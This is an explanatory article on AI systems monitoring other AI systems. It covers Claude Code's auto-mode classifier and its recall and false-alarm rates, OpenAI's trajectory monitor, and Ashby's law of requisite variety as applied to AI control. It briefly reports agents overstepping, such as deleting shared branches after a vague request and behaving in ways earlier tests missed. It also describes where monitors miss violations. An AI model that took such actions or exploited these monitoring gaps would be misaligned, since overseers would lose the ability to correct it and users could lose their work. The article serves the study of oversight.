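# Whether AI Systems Can Monitor and Regulate Other AI Systems

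## What it means for one AI system to monitor or regulate another

AI oversight of AI is the use of one artificial intelligence system to check what another does. Both are usually large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write code. A model becomes an agent when it is connected to tools that let it run commands and edit files over many steps. Agents now do a good deal of the programming and research inside the companies that build them, and people or other AI systems have to check that work.

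Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an example of one AI system monitoring another. In its original setting, the agent asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. On 24 March 2026, the company released an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model judges risky actions before they run (Simon Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them, roughly as an agent inside Anthropic once did. Auto mode should block the command because the request was vague, nobody can undo the deletion, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The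 agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and turns to a person.

### Monitoring and regulating

That example combines monitoring and regulation. The second model monitors by observing an action and reporting whether it is acceptable. The software around it then stops the action, which goes beyond monitoring. Regulating something means keeping it within acceptable bounds, which requires the ability to intervene as well as observe.

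*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides regulation into a repeating control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Its running example is a thermostat. A thermometer senses the room's temperature, a rule compares the reading with the setting, and the heating comes on or stays off. The next reading reflects any effect of the heating, so the system can correct itself. Decision-making maps each thing the system can sense to a response, which may be to do nothing. Without the heating, the thermometer and the rule would still work, but the system could not warm the room.

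The vocabulary comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, used "regulator" for the mechanism that compensates and "disturbance" for whatever it has to compensate for. Public bodies that supervise an industry are also called regulators, but "authority" is the better word for them because it is an open question whether they regulate anything in Ashby's sense.

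Chin and colleagues take a finer division from the management literature, in which a detector measures what is happening, an assessor compares it with a standard, an effector changes behaviour, and a communications network carries information between them. An AI monitor acts as the detector and the assessor. Someone or something else has to decide whether to block the action, pause the session, retrain the model or ignore the alarm, and then carry out that decision.

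*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) uses the word "regulator" a little more loosely. It studies "judges", language models that read another model's output and report what is wrong with it, and it counts a judge as a regulator once a system acts on its reports. Elsewhere it describes the judge as the sensing half of a regulator. The two descriptions are consistent if the regulator is the judge plus whatever responds to it. On that reading, even an excellent monitor regulates nothing if nothing responds to its reports, and a bad monitor can push a system the wrong way if its reports directly control that system.

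Companies differ in when their monitors hand a decision to a person. Auto mode blocks actions by itself and brings in a person only after repeated refusals, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

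According to Chin and colleagues, control requires more than a working loop. Somebody has to set the goals and be able to change them. In auto mode, Anthropic and its users do this through more than twenty default rules about what to block, a list of exceptions, and a description of which servers and services to trust. The system also needs a wide enough range of responses for the disturbances it meets, a condition called requisite variety, on which Ashby stated a theorem. Finally, the goals of the parts have to agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A thermometer meets this last condition easily, but an AI monitor is a language model with dispositions of its own from training, which makes the condition harder to meet.

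### What monitors read, and when

The simplest AI monitors read finished outputs, such as an answer, a summary or a piece of code. Kumar and colleagues note that a general-purpose judge sees the user's request and the answer, perhaps with a scoring guide. Judges that check summaries often get the source document as well. Standard templates have no place for the policy the judged system was supposed to follow or the tools it called.

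Other monitors read the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This may reveal a bad intention before the model acts on it, but the written reasoning may not match whatever produced the action. Action monitors avoid this problem by reading what the agent did, such as the commands it ran and the files it touched. Auto mode uses an action monitor. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's own prose, so that the agent's justifications cannot sway the verdict. Anthropic regards action and chain-of-thought monitors as complementary. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an action monitor may catch a forbidden command from a model that hides its intentions, and a chain-of-thought monitor may catch bad intentions behind commands that all look harmless.

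Action monitors differ in how much they read at once. Many safety controls check one action at a time. OpenAI found this inadequate for a model that works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result no user would approve of. Its newer monitor reads the whole trajectory.

Activation monitors examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it runs. A small classifier can learn from labelled examples which patterns tend to accompany a behavior such as deception. This requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside customer usually lacks.

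Unlike the other kinds of monitor, which wait for a system to act, an auditing agent puts questions and staged situations to a model, follows up on odd responses and writes a report. It is best used before release, when developers can still hold a model back. The other kinds can work at any stage. During training, they can read a model's practice attempts, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes wider monitoring of this kind after a security incident that summer. They can also score test results before release and watch live work once the model is in use.

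Live monitoring is useful even when the tests before release are good, because no test reproduces the conditions of use exactly. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is the best available example. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added the trajectory monitor before restoring access. When it replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards on a small sample, but the point about the limits of testing doesn't depend on that sample.

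### Why the checking is passing to machines

Part of the reason is volume. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. This ratio measures running time rather than useful output, but watching all of that work live would take about three full-time people per researcher. The tasks are also getting longer. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, estimated that one model could complete tasks that would take a skilled person "at least" 16 hours, a figure cited in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder reported that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

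*The End of Code Review* (2026) draws the conclusion most bluntly, proposing that an independent agent review the code other agents write, with people stepping in when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set level of risk. The paper argues that if people must approve all this code, the queue grows with every gain in writing speed, and reviewers under time pressure start approving changes without checking them properly. That is hard to dispute, but the failure of human review at scale is not evidence that machine review succeeds, and much depends on how independent the reviewing agent really is.

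The other part of the reason is attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked through a coding session with the usual permission requests. Partway through, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the testers were not working on their own code and the company that ran the study sells the alternative. People can still be useful reviewers, though. The same article reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. How often people are asked, and what they are asked about, seems to matter a great deal.

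Some engineers want to automate governing as well as monitoring. In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, Rahul Chandel describes a platform that sent two million messages a second across 47 markets while legal review of each new algorithm took weeks. He proposes building the rules into the system itself. A reader objected that governance requires those who govern to be separate from what they govern. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and software would only apply them. The software would handle routine compliance decisions, and would stop and call a person for anything difficult. This reply concedes much of the objection. Speed is a reason to automate the enforcement of settled rules, but it doesn't determine who should judge the unsettled cases, which are the ones a monitor most needs to get right.

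### Recall and false positives

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable behaviour that it flags. Both are needed, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

The table gives counts for auto mode from three tests. The launch figures come from two sets of real actions by agents at Anthropic, one of 52 violations and one of 10,000 ordinary commands, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages. The study of paid testers ran the same dangerous commands past the monitor. The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of an outside stress test.

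| Test | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Recall | Acceptable actions flagged | Acceptable actions passed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch figures | about 43 | about 9 | 83% | about 40 | about 9,960 | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, tester study: monitor | 937 | 116 | 89% | no count | no count | unknown |
| Anthropic, tester study: people | 143 | 910 | 13.6% | no count | no count | unknown |
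| BestHub, stress test | 27 | 115 | 19% | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |

Recall figures for what is nominally one monitor range from 19% to 89%, so anyone quoting one should also describe the test behind it. BestHub's test used 128 scenarios based on routine system administration, with instructions that varied in how specific they were and how much damage an error could do. A Claude model labelled the results, with some human verification. Coverage explains a little of the gap, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without showing them to the monitor. But the monitor still missed 70% of the violations among the 160 actions that did reach it. The difficulty of the scenarios probably accounts for much of the rest, and nobody should treat this row as typical. The launch figure is also uncertain, since it rests on only 52 violations and the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere from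 about 70% to 91%. In the tester study, a monitor that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Kumar and colleagues guard against this last problem by using balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of acceptable items left alone. Guessing would score 0.5. The launch figures give a score of 0.91, and the stress test gives just under 0.5.

Designers can trade missed violations against false alarms. Auto mode first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, which misses 6.6% of real violations and flags 8.5% of ordinary commands. A slower second pass then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

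Even a 0.4% false-positive rate can make most flags false when violations are rare. If 10 actions in 10,000 were violations, then at the launch rates the monitor would flag about 8 of them along with 40 harmless actions, so five flags in six would be false. That is tolerable for auto mode, because the agent usually only has to retry once after a false alarm. If the monitor called a person each time, people would soon become inattentive again, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

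### What the evidence has to settle

Whether AI systems can monitor and regulate other AI systems depends on what any regulator must have, whether documents such as policies, risk assessments and audit reports can provide it, and whether an AI monitor can.

No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. A theorem holds for every regulator that meets its conditions, including those not yet built, but someone still has to check whether a given monitor meets them. Legal analysis can establish what a rule requires a company to record and who may act on those records. Field studies can show what companies and auditors did under real rules, though seldom with a clean comparison. Experiments let researchers change one thing, such as what the monitor reads, and measure the effect on recall, usually with violations they staged themselves. Incident records can show how monitors fail against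 real violations, but only if somebody noticed the failure.

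## The law of requisite variety and its proof

The law of requisite variety is a theorem about what any regulator must have. Ashby (1956) proved it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* by counting entries in a table. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or moves a system has. The law sets a lower limit on the variety of outcomes, given how many different disturbances can occur and how many different responses the regulator can make.

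Ashby counts variety because a good regulator stops the variety of the disturbances from reaching whatever it protects. He illustrates this with a buyer choosing between two water baths, each with a thermostat. The buyer exposes both to similar disturbances for a day and compares the temperature records. One record fluctuates and the other is nearly flat. The flat record belongs to the better bath, and nobody could tell from it when the cold draughts came. Similarly, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is doing.

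A tortoise protects itself with a shell, which reduces the effect of many kinds of bites and blows to almost nothing. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each thrust with the right parry. The law is mainly about the fencer's kind of defence, although shells also matter.

### The game between disturbance and regulator

Ashby's proof starts from a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator), played on a table of letters. D moves first and picks a row. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R tries to get a particular letter, say *a*.

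In Ashby's opening example, a table with three rows and three columns, every row contains *a*, *b* and *c*, so R can get any of them whatever D does. Anyone who can tell R which letter to aim for then has complete control of the outcome. In another of his tables, with five rows and four columns, R can always force *a* but can't get *b* when D picks the third row, which has no *b*. R can never get *c*, because *c* isn't in the table.

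To get a general result, Ashby excludes tables in which a column contains the same letter twice. Where a letter repeats in a column, R can make the same move against two different disturbances and get the same outcome, so R doesn't need to tell them apart. Without repeats, if D changes its move and R doesn't, the outcome changes. Ashby's example of a table without repeats, shown below, has nine moves for D and three for R. The added last column shows one of R's best strategies.

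| D's move | α | β | γ | A best reply and its outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, k |
| 4 | b | b | b | α, b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, c |
| 6 | h | h | m | α, h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, h |

Suppose D plays every row at some point, and R must choose one reply to each. A letter appears at most once in each column, so with three columns it appears at most three times. It can therefore be the outcome for at most three of D's nine moves, so R needs at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. By the same reasoning, any table of this kind with r rows and c columns requires at least r/c different outcomes.

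Ashby puts the argument slightly differently. R goes down the table marking one letter in each row and tries to mark the same letter each time, which requires a new column for each row. After three rows R has used every column, so it must mark a different letter in the fourth.

The theorem shows that R can't reduce the number of outcomes to two here, but it doesn't guarantee that R can reduce it to three. The fewest R can achieve is five. Row 4 contains only *b*, and the letters in row 5 appear nowhere else, so each of these rows adds one outcome. The other seven rows add at least three more, because no letter can cover more than three of them. If R played the same column every time, there would be nine outcomes.

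### The law in bits

It is often easier to measure variety in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Division then becomes subtraction, and the theorem reads:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

V_O is the variety of the outcomes, V_D the variety of the disturbances and V_R the variety of the regulator's moves. In the table above, V_D is about 3.17 bits and V_R about 1.58, so V_O is at least 1.58 bits, which is again three outcomes. Doubling the number of moves available to R lowers this limit by one bit. When V_D stays the same, only raising V_R can lower the limit, which is what Ashby means when he writes that only "variety can destroy variety".

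Real situations usually contain repeats, and one of Ashby's exercises shows how they help. A butler expects a guest but doesn't know which one. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs B, so the butler needs only two moves (the drinks) to handle three disturbances (the possible guests).

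If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, it can take care of up to k rows per column, and the limit drops to r/(kc). In bits:

V_O ≥ V_D − log k − V_R

The new term, log k, measures the slack. In the butler example, the guest ends up either satisfied or unsatisfied, and k is 2. With three guests, the formula gives 3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75, which is less than one, so it allows a single outcome.

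These formulas treat all moves alike, however often they happen. To account for frequency, Ashby replaces the counts with entropy, the measure of average uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. H(D), H(R) and H(E) are the uncertainties about the disturbance, the regulator's move and the outcome. H(R | D) is the uncertainty about R's move that remains once the disturbance is known. The rule against repeats becomes H(E | R) ≥ H(D | R), which means that when R's move is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance.

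The derivation then takes three steps. The joint uncertainty of D and R comes to the same total in whichever order we add it up:

H(D) + H(R | D) = H(R) + H(D | R)

The rule against repeats lets us replace H(D | R) with something at least as large:

H(D) + H(R | D) ≤ H(R) + H(E | R)

The right-hand side is now the joint uncertainty of R and E, which can't be more than H(R) + H(E). Therefore:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R)

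If the disturbance completely determines R's reply, H(R | D) is zero and the limit is H(D) − H(R), much as before. If R's replies are partly random, H(R | D) is positive and raises the limit. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances (3 bits) and the regulator uses four replies equally often (2 bits). If the disturbance determines each reply, the uncertainty about the outcome could be as low as 1 bit. If one of R's two bits is random, it can't be lower than 2 bits. A large repertoire therefore helps a regulator only if its replies depend on the disturbance. Slack lowers this limit too, by an amount K.

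Ashby insists that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a fact about how letters can be arranged in a table, much like the fact that four objects can form a square and three can't, so no invention will overturn it. Experiments can only establish the table for a given case, meaning which outcomes follow from which combinations of disturbance and response. Disputing a particular application therefore requires disputing the table or the counts.

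### The regulator as a communication channel

Information about a disturbance has to reach the regulator, and the regulator's response has to reach the world, just as a fencer has to see a thrust before parrying it. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity to transmit information. Shannon's Theorem 10 sets the same limit for noise on a line, where the capacity of a correction channel limits how much noise it can remove. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in 1991), Ashby writes that he noticed the connection only after he had found his law.

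An exercise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a general who faces an army of ten divisions. Each division can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, so complete regulation requires 10,000,000 bits a day. The general's intelligence comes from ten signallers, who each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That is 10 × 60 × 480 × 2 = 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the requirement. Hiring more signallers wouldn't fix this, because he can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. Even with perfect intelligence, that limits him to 360,000 bits a day, or 3.6% of the requirement.

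Generals can win battles without complete regulation, since many different enemy manoeuvres lead to the same result. Ashby made up the figures for the exercise. The variety of a real army would be hard to count, because it depends on which differences between manoeuvres matter.

In other cases the regulator has more than enough capacity. Ashby describes an insect whose optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second. If ten separate dangers may each be present or absent every second, the insect has to deal with 10 bits a second and has 2,000 available. We can also use a regulator's capacity to estimate the disturbances it faces. A ship's bridge can signal one of nine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second, about 6.3 bits a second altogether. Since this is normally enough to keep a ship safe, the gusts, traffic and shoals the ship meets normally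 amount to no more than 6.3 bits a second.

Ashby's most provocative example is Hitler. He says Hitler's power to regulate Germany was exactly that of one man, even though it looked total. Ashby admits that this claim still needs testing. It also depends on counting only what passes through Hitler himself, and a regulator can do a great deal through other regulators.

Ashby discusses this possibility later in the book. Suppose a water bath needs correcting up or down 100 times a day for a year, which makes 36,500 one-bit decisions. Its owner could make them all by hand, or could build a thermostat, which might take 1,000 bits of design decisions. The owner would then get about 36 times as much regulation as he put in. This doesn't break the law, because the thermostat takes the rest of its information directly from the water. Ashby calls this supplementation. In the same way, twenty men who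 could never adjust the temperature and humidity of two thousand rooms by hand might manage it by maintaining air-conditioners, though the air-conditioners would still need enough variety to regulate the rooms.

### Acting on causes and acting on errors

In Ashby's game, R sees D's move and replies before there is any outcome. A mouse does this when it reaches its hole before the cat's claws arrive. A thermostat can't, because it receives no information about a cold flask being carried to the bath until the water starts to cool. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) calls the thermostat's method error-controlled regulation, because the regulator responds to the error in the outcome, whereas a cause-controlled regulator responds to the disturbance itself.

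The table shows that error control can't be perfect. Suppose again that no column contains a repeat, but that R's move now depends only on the outcome. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, R would make the same move against both, and the same letter would appear twice in one column, which contradicts the assumption. So every disturbance must lead to a different outcome, and R has not reduced the variety of outcomes. Ashby also argues, more intuitively, that the regulator gets its information through the quantity it is trying to hold steady, so the steadier it holds that quantity, the less information it gets.

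Thermostats work anyway, because a bath can be slightly too cold without harm. The small error turns on the heating, which prevents a large one. Ashby makes the same point about an animal that gets thirsty and finds water well before it would have died. Error control works only if there are states between acceptable and disastrous, and the system stays in them long enough for the regulator to act.

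Conant and Ashby use a cow to show the difference between error control and cause control. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production when the blood gets colder. But when ice-cold air blows past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The brain centre is only a backup. Conant and Ashby regard error control as primitive, since cause control can in principle remove all the variation in the outcome. That seems a little harsh, because cause control works only against disturbances that the regulator can sense in advance, and an error may be the first sign of any others.

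Speed matters for the same reason. A cause-controlled regulator that responds too late has to correct errors instead. Ashby mentions the sheaths that speed up nerve signals, and merchants who cable ahead about a perishable cargo so that the port can prepare for the ship.

### The good regulator theorem

The law specifies how many moves a regulator needs, but not how it should choose among them. Conant and Ashby's theorem addresses that choice, but it is much weaker than their paper's title, which suggests that the regulator must be a model of what it regulates. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* puts the number of citations of their paper at over 1,700.

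Conant and Ashby start with a set S of states of the system, a set R of responses by the regulator and a set Z of outcomes. Each combination of a state and a response leads to one outcome. The states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state, and an optimal regulator minimizes H(Z), the uncertainty about the outcome. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from S to R, which means it gives exactly one response to each state.

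The proof assumes that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response in a given state and sometimes another, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable and so lower H(Z). This is a contradiction, because an optimal regulator already makes H(Z) as low as possible. All the responses it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so all but one can be dropped without changing the outcome, which leaves a mapping from states to responses.

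A mapping can send several states to the same response. Ashby's butler pours sherry for both Mr A and Mr C, so his "model" of the guests has only two kinds of guest. Conant and Ashby claim an isomorphism in their summary, but they don't prove one, since that would need a separate response for every state. They acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful without being models in their sense, but call these unnecessarily complex.

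In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper. He notes that the proof assumes a regulator with perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that copied the state as its response would count as a model. Even after some repairs, the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator behaves as if it had worked out the state and then chosen a response, whether or not it does so internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that the regulator could give the same response to every state. These criticisms seem right, but an optimal regulator still has to respond differently to different states wherever the same response would make the outcome less predictable than it could be.

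Wentworth then looks for conditions under which a regulator really must contain a model. In his version, the regulator first sees some data about the system and decides what to remember. It then receives information that determines which problem it has to solve. A sailor who sees a chart once, and learns only afterwards which harbour to make for, has to remember the whole chart. Wentworth proves that if the regulator must choose optimally, keeps as little information as possible and faces a wide enough range of later problems, its memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states given the first data. Such a memory deserves to be called a model, but the proof requires far stronger conditions than the original theorem.

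Wentworth's repair for imperfect knowledge uses expected utility, a measure of how good the outcomes are, and he wasn't sure that it would work for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version that works for entropy. The difference between the two measures matters in practice because minimal entropy only means that the outcome is predictable, so a regulator that caused the same disaster every time would be optimal by Conant and Ashby's definition.

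Richens and colleagues take another route. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of as many as n steps, in a world with finitely many states. The agent sees the whole state, can reach any state from any other, and faces rules that don't change. Its chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Asking the agent to choose between pairs of goals reveals which it finds more achievable, and from enough of these choices one can work out how the world behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most:

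√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and a perfect agent pursues goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. An agent half as successful needs goals about twice as long for the same accuracy. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model still had a low average error.

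This result is much better evidence of a model than the 1970 theorem, but it applies only to agents with varied, long-range goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about these probabilities. Their theorem also assumes the agent sees everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption and extends the result to less general agents.

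In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but they change what "model" means. In their theorem, an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings that it updates as signals come in. These beliefs belong partly to the observer's description, and they may be trivial. This accounts for the many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model inside, but it also means that knowing something is a good regulator tells us very little about what is in it.

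### What the law leaves out

Having enough variety is necessary for regulation but doesn't guarantee it. In Ashby's table with five rows, R has four moves and still can't get *c*. In the table with nine rows, R has enough moves for the law to allow as few as three outcomes, but R can only get the number down to five. The law also concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether any of them is good.

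The law also does not measure intelligence. A brilliant player and a dull one face the same limit if they have the same three columns. The brilliant player is more likely to find the strategy that reduces the outcomes to five, and might also think of a new move, but that move would simply be a fourth column. A very simple regulator, such as a thermostat, can have all the variety its task requires.

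The biggest exception comes from the world itself. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn write the law with a term K for buffering, which is the variety that disappears without any action by the regulator:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

The tortoise's shell counts as part of K. People often cite a stronger version of the law, in which a regulator must have at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this as a general rule because it leaves out K. Their counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. It can only increase or decrease its random movement, but that is normally enough to get it somewhere favourable.

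Ashby had described the same kind of regulation in a golfer who looks for a lost ball by wandering about until he finds it. This method needs hardly any variety, but it works only if the regulator can survive wrong moves. The golfer loses only time, and the bacterium can usually leave a bad spot before it dies. If the first wrong move is fatal, the regulator must respond correctly the first time, so it needs a different response for each disturbance, except those that the environment absorbs or that the same response can handle.

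## What the law implies for regulating advanced AI

Some writers use Ashby's law to argue that people can't regulate AI systems much more capable than themselves. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI has more variety than the people who oversee it.
2. A regulator needs at least as much variety as the thing it regulates.
3. So people can't regulate an advanced AI.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim that a regulator needs matching variety is doubtful, since it is the strong version of the law, which Heylighen and Joslyn reject. But examining where the argument fails can still help identify what a regulator of AI would need.

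### Who makes the argument

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem among arguments from many other fields, and concludes that AI can at best be made safer, never fully safe. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) that keeps improving itself, because a solution to the hardest case would also handle the easier ones. That's true, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible doesn't show whether the easier ones are. Yampolskiy himself calls a program that plays noughts and crosses fully controllable, and he leaves to future work the cases in between, which include today's coding agents.

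In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) extends the pessimism to monitoring, explicitly including monitoring by AI systems. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict, from any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show. He argues that this is impossible because new behaviour can emerge when parts that looked safe separately interact.

This is a much harder test than most monitors have to pass. Auto mode only has to recognise a dangerous command when the agent issues it, so nobody has to predict before training that the model will learn to write one. The number of possible combinations of capabilities, which Yampolskiy also emphasises, is less alarming than it looks. Ten possible capabilities make 1,024 combinations, but ten yes-or-no answers identify the right one, so the hard part is getting those answers right.

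Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), a project of the Future of Life Institute, makes a related argument from speed and bandwidth. Aguirre holds that people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of the company. While this executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company, or more than two weeks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 435* (2025) that the staff mean well but can't wait, so they find ways to make decisions without the boss. He finds this "quite persuasive".

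The analogy is good because it doesn't require anyone to be malicious. It describes the same problem that Ashby's general faced, whose signallers could carry only a small fraction of what he needed to know. But many people already control organisations they can't follow in detail. A company's board may meet only a few times a year, and it can still dismiss the chief executive. Slow oversight fails when the reports that reach the board are misleading, or when the damage is done between meetings. Aguirre cites diverging goals as well as the difference in speed. He allows that developers might in theory build controllable systems through formal verification and very gradual increases in capability, but he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

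### How much variety an advanced AI has

Ashby's law concerns disturbances to particular quantities, so how much relevant variety an AI has depends on what the regulator is trying to protect. A model that writes a thousand words, choosing each from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 15,600 bits of variety, and no person could prepare a separate response to each possible text. But nearly all of these texts are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases of one another. If the only concern is whether the text reveals a patient's name, the regulator only has to distinguish texts that reveal it from texts that don't.

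Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could keep control of their food supply without controlling every AI system that farmers and shops use. They would only have to deal with those systems' effects on the food supply.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety). They apply this mainly to the system that is trying to stay in control. A boiler may be powerful enough to heat a house in a blizzard, but it won't if somebody has configured it never to run at full power. A military commander may have enough troops to stop an attack but have them in the wrong place. Chin and colleagues argue that Ashby's law concerns effective variety, so unused capacity doesn't count toward satisfying it.

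The same distinction between what an AI can do and what it will do applies to the AI under supervision, where it seems to help the overseers. A coding agent that could write malicious software may spend all its time fixing ordinary bugs, and its monitor then faces only the variety of ordinary bug fixes. But people can see only what the agent has done so far. Removing the agent's access to a server reduces what it can do there, whereas training usually reduces only what it tends to do, which can change with the circumstances. An overseer who relies on an agent doing less than it can should therefore ask what keeps it from doing more.

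The problem can arise without superintelligence. Chin and colleagues describe courts flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and journals flooded with fake submissions. Each item may be easy to deal with, but together they exceed what the institution can handle. Regulators can also lack variety in time, like a thermostat that takes one reading a year. And AI can reduce human variety when people lose skills they no longer practise, or when a company dismisses staff because it wrongly believes AI can replace them.

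So AI systems often do have more variety than their overseers. Even systems that aren't especially clever can have more because of their speed and volume.

### Why a stop button needs so little variety

*Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) extends the claim that a regulator needs matching variety. Its version, based on work by Yaneer Bar-Yam, requires an efficient controller to be at least as complex as whatever it controls. If this held without exception, the pessimists would be right, because people clearly can't match the complexity of a large model.

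A stop button shows why it doesn't. Ashby's simplest version of the theorem excludes tables in which the same outcome appears more than once in a column. In the table below, every entry in the right-hand column is the same outcome.

| Agent's next action | Regulator allows it | Regulator stops the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | tests run | no work, no harm |
| Fixes a bug | bug fixed | no work, no harm |
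| Deletes a shared branch | colleagues lose work | no work, no harm |
| Sends customer data outside | data leaks | no work, no harm |

There are four disturbances and two responses, and one outcome appears four times in a column. The limit is therefore 4 / (4 × 2) = 0.5, which is less than one, so the law allows the regulator to hold the outcome steady. The limit would still be 0.5 with a million rows. Because a single move handles every disturbance, the person pressing the button doesn't need to understand any of them.

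Permanently switching off an AI system regulates it perfectly, but the system then does no useful work. To benefit from it, the overseer has to know when to switch it off and when to leave it on.

Suppose an agent can take 1,024 types of action, all equally common, and 24 of them are harmful. Identifying the exact type of an action takes 10 bits. Deciding whether to press the button takes far less, because the answer is nearly always no:

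−(24/1024) log₂(24/1024) − (1000/1024) log₂(1000/1024) ≈ 0.16 bits per action

The regulator also needs to know which 24 types are harmful. There are about 2^161 ways to choose 24 types from 1,024, so specifying the list takes about 161 bits, which someone has to supply only once. This is less information than Ashby allowed for designing a thermostat.

The example makes the regulator's job look easier than it is, though, because the actions arrive already sorted into types. Sorting them is most of the work. The same command to delete old branches can be harmless or harmful, depending on which branches the user meant. Chin and colleagues mention the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. More ways to respond to a person in the road would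 not have helped unless the car recognised that she was one.

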